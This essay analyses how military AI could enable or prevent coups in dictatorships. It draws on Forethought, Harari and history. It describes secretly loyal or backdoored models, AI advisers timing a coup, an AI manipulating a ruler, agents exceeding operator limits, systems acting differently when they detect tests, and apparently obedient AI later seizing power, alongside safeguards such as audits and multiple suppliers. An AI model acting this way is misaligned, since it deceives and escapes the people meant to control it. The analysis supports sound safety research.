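To show how these dangers could combine, Forethought describes a hypothetical American project director who makes all new military AI secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director's robots surround the White House. The same plan could work against a dictator, perhaps more easily, because a dictator has usually weakened the courts, legislators and journalists that an American usurper would still face. Few people could then object to whoever captured the dictator's machines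 and took over the country.

A dictator can control engineers in ways that a democratic government cannot, such as confining them to a guarded compound, reading their messages and threatening their families. Stalin's secret police held the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in a prison workshop, where he designed a successful bomber. Test pilots could find out whether the bomber flew, but a ruler who asked imprisoned engineers for a loyal AI system might have no comparable way to test its loyalty.

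Plotters who controlled an AI adviser could also use it to solve their coordination problem. Forethought suggests that if officers all relied on the same system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy recommend a coup at the same moment. Each officer might then guess that his colleagues had just received the same advice.

### Foreign suppliers as members of the coalition

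Most dictators would have to buy much of this technology abroad. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. AI models are easier to get, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and run. The developer can't switch off a downloaded model, but the ruler still needs somebody to supply a better one later. He may also be unable to tell whether the model he has was secretly trained to serve someone else.

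Even the United States has had trouble with an AI supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) discusses the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI prototypes for the Department of Defense. The two sides later disagreed about limits on the use of its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, both of which a dictator would want AI for. In 2026 the Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk.

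Wei and Shu describe several ways a supplier can limit what an army does without formal authority over it. The supplier can write restrictions into the model or the contract, change the model's behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw the service. It can also keep the customer from finding out why the model refused a request. Over time, officers may get used to what the model will and won't do, and plan accordingly.

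Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. The state would own the software that assigns tasks to models, records the results and determines who must approve an action, so it could swap one company's model for another's. They did not test the proposal. It would help a dictator whose supplier changed its policy, but he would then depend on the officials who ran the state's software, because they could block or redirect orders.

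If a ruler would fall without a foreign supplier, that supplier is in effect a member of his coalition. Russia arguably holds this position in Niger under Tchiani. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) tested how much foreign sponsors help, using data on all the autocratic client regimes of the great powers between 1946 and 2010. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse, while sponsorship by the United States, Britain or France had no association with a regime's survival.

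Casey (2024) argues in *Up in Arms* that superpower aid to friendly dictators often backfired. Casey attributes the difference in how Soviet and Western clients fared to coups. The Soviet Union imposed effective measures to prevent them, while the Western powers did not, which left their clients vulnerable to their own armies. This fits the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him.

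The Soviet advantage may have other causes. Many Soviet clients had a well-organised communist party, which may have helped them last anyway, and Soviet troops stood ready to rescue several regimes in Eastern Europe. The protection also depended on Moscow. Afghanistan's president, Mohammad Najibullah, lost his Soviet aid at the start of 1992 and fell that April. An earlier Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, had repeatedly asked Moscow for troops, but in December 1979 Soviet forces stormed his palace and killed him.

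If the pattern holds for AI, a ruler would gain little from a foreign company that sold him drones and left his generals in charge of them. A company that also set up the command system and watched his officers for signs of a plot would protect him better. But that company, and perhaps its government, would know as much about his insiders as he did. It might also lose little if he fell, since his successor would probably need the same service. He could buy from both American and Chinese companies to avoid depending on either, if their governments allowed it and his engineers could make the systems work together.

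### Slave soldiers and their masters

Rulers have tried before to replace troublesome elites with fighters who had no ties to those elites. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers bought boys and young men from distant, mostly non-Muslim peoples and trained them as soldiers. These recruits had no local relatives to favour and owed their careers to the ruler.

The Abbasid caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled from 833 to 842, built up a large force of Turkic slave soldiers and moved with them to a new capital, Samarra. In 861 Turkic soldiers killed his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and for most of the next decade the troops in Samarra made and overthrew caliphs. In Egypt, slave soldiers known as mamluks killed Sultan Turanshah in 1250 after he began promoting his own followers over the mamluks he had inherited from his father. Mamluks then ruled Egypt and Syria until 1517.

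Replacing such a force was dangerous too. The Ottoman Janissaries, a corps that began with slave recruits, rebelled in 1622 amid rumours that Sultan Osman II planned a new army, and he was dead within days. Two centuries later, Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps after making sure his artillery would support him.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compare how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings relied on feudal lords for their armies, which let the lords impose limits on them that made politics more stable. Sultans with slave soldiers had less need to bargain with local notables. If this is right, depending less on local elites made these sultans less secure.

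But the two regions differed in many other ways. European kingdoms increasingly let the eldest son inherit, and Kokkonen and Sundell's research suggests that this alone made kings harder to depose. The comparison also cannot show what would have happened to a particular sultan if he had relied on local lords instead.

Machines have some advantages over mamluks (slave soldiers) for a modern ruler. Mamluks had their own ambitions and commanders, and could put one of themselves on the throne, which no existing military robot could do. A mamluk was often loyal to the man who had bought and trained him but not to that man's heir, whereas an heir could take control of machines as soon as he had valid credentials.

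Other differences favour the ruler's enemies. A plotter in Cairo had to win over mamluks one by one or through their commanders, but someone who altered a single AI model might change whom every machine using it obeyed. The people who train and maintain the machines may therefore be the closest equivalent to the kingmakers of Samarra. They would be fewer than the mamluks and could not fight in the streets themselves, but they would not need to if they controlled the machines.

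### Whether the AI would obey

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators have reason to fear AI itself as well as the people who control it. An AI system might be able to take over a dictatorship by manipulating one suspicious man, whereas in a democracy it would have to manipulate many institutions that check each other. Harari imagines a system that wakes a ruler at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. If the ruler always believes such warnings, the system can control him, but if he ignores them, he may miss a real plot.

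Harari compares this to the position of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31, after a warning that the ancient historian Josephus says came from the emperor's sister-in-law, Antonia. A ruler who had replaced his informants with a single AI system might have no one to warn him.

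Even without seeking power, the system in Harari's story could be wrong, or secretly loyal to somebody who wanted the minister dead. A further danger, which developers can't yet rule out, is an AI system that pursues aims of its own. Some AI agents have already gone beyond the limits their operators set. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it was still difficult to make AI systems keep to their rules when somebody deliberately tries to get round them. It advised against deploying AI in the military until the systems were far more robust, because a single bad response might cause a catastrophe.

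An armed system that exceeded its instructions, as the model did in these tests, could start a battle with the regular army without the ruler's order, even if it was not working against him. The tests were of a general-purpose product, however, not a system built to guard a ruler. OpenAI could wait, but a ruler who expected a coup next month might use the system anyway, especially if his staff were afraid to tell him about the failed tests.

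Later systems may be easier to control. Forethought expects methods of detecting secret loyalties to become much more sophisticated, although methods of hiding them will improve too. An AI guard also has fewer kinds of task than a general-purpose product, so engineers could test it more thoroughly.

A machine guard's behaviour in a coup, when the ruler would need it most, would be the hardest to test. Forethought thinks armies are more likely to deploy systems that nobody has trained on coup attempts, so it may be unclear beforehand whose orders those systems would follow in one. For example, two generals might both claim to speak for a ruler nobody could reach. The ruler could rehearse a coup, but a system that detected the test might behave differently in a real one, and his officers would learn from the rehearsal how the machines were likely to react.

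A fault might also stay hidden until the system had real power. Forethought describes coups in which AI systems that only seem obedient help somebody take over and later seize power from him. A disobedient system that passed the ruler's tests would be more dangerous than an obviously unreliable one, which few people would risk using. If developers learned to build reliably obedient AI, they would remove this danger but make the credentials that control it more valuable to a usurper.

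### Who in a dictatorship would want safeguards

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, that no one person command enough machines to stage a coup, and that auditors check models for secret loyalties. It wrote these recommendations for democracies but says many of the principles apply more widely. In a dictatorship, each safeguard would appeal to different people.

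A ruler would have his own reasons for using several suppliers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier independently has a 5% chance of providing secretly disloyal software. Suppose also that each supplier's software runs an equal share of the machines, and that a coup needs more than half of the machines.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that disloyal software runs more than half of the machines | Chance that disloyal software runs at least some of them |
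|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 23% |

Dividing the work among suppliers makes a takeover much less likely but raises the chance that some of the machines are disloyal. A disloyal minority could still do harm if it guarded the palace. The numbers also hold only if the suppliers are independent. Forethought points out that several companies could build military systems using AI from the same developer, and a single secret loyalty could then spread to all of them.

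The ruler would also want other people's work audited, and audits depend heavily on access. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only observe the model from outside did not. A ruler could force a domestic company to open its records, but a foreign one might refuse. He would also have to trust the auditors, who would know which loyalties their methods could not detect. He could hire a second team to check the first, as other rulers have set up rival secret police.

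Simpler precautions would help against tampering. Forethought suggests having several people review all the code used to develop a model, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places so anyone can check whether it has changed. The fingerprint does not help if the model was disloyal from the start. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies limit who may use their most advanced internal systems and set up two bodies to oversee that use. In a dictatorship, the ruler or his security chief could fill both bodies with his own people.

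A rule requiring joint approval to use the machines would divide the coalition, because generals and ministers would want it and a strong ruler would reject it. He might accept a version that bound only his subordinates, under which a minister would need a colleague's consent but the ruler would not. That version would protect him from ministers who acted alone, but ministers who feared him would be no safer.

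Forethought hopes that even powerful leaders will support limits as long as they don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power. An established dictator already knows he is in that position. The argument is stronger just after a ruler dies, when several insiders might succeed him and each has reason to fear the others, as was the case among Stalin's associates in 1953. Meng's research suggests that leaders who start out weak are the ones who accept real constraints. The insiders would have to agree on limits before any of them gained sole control of the machines.
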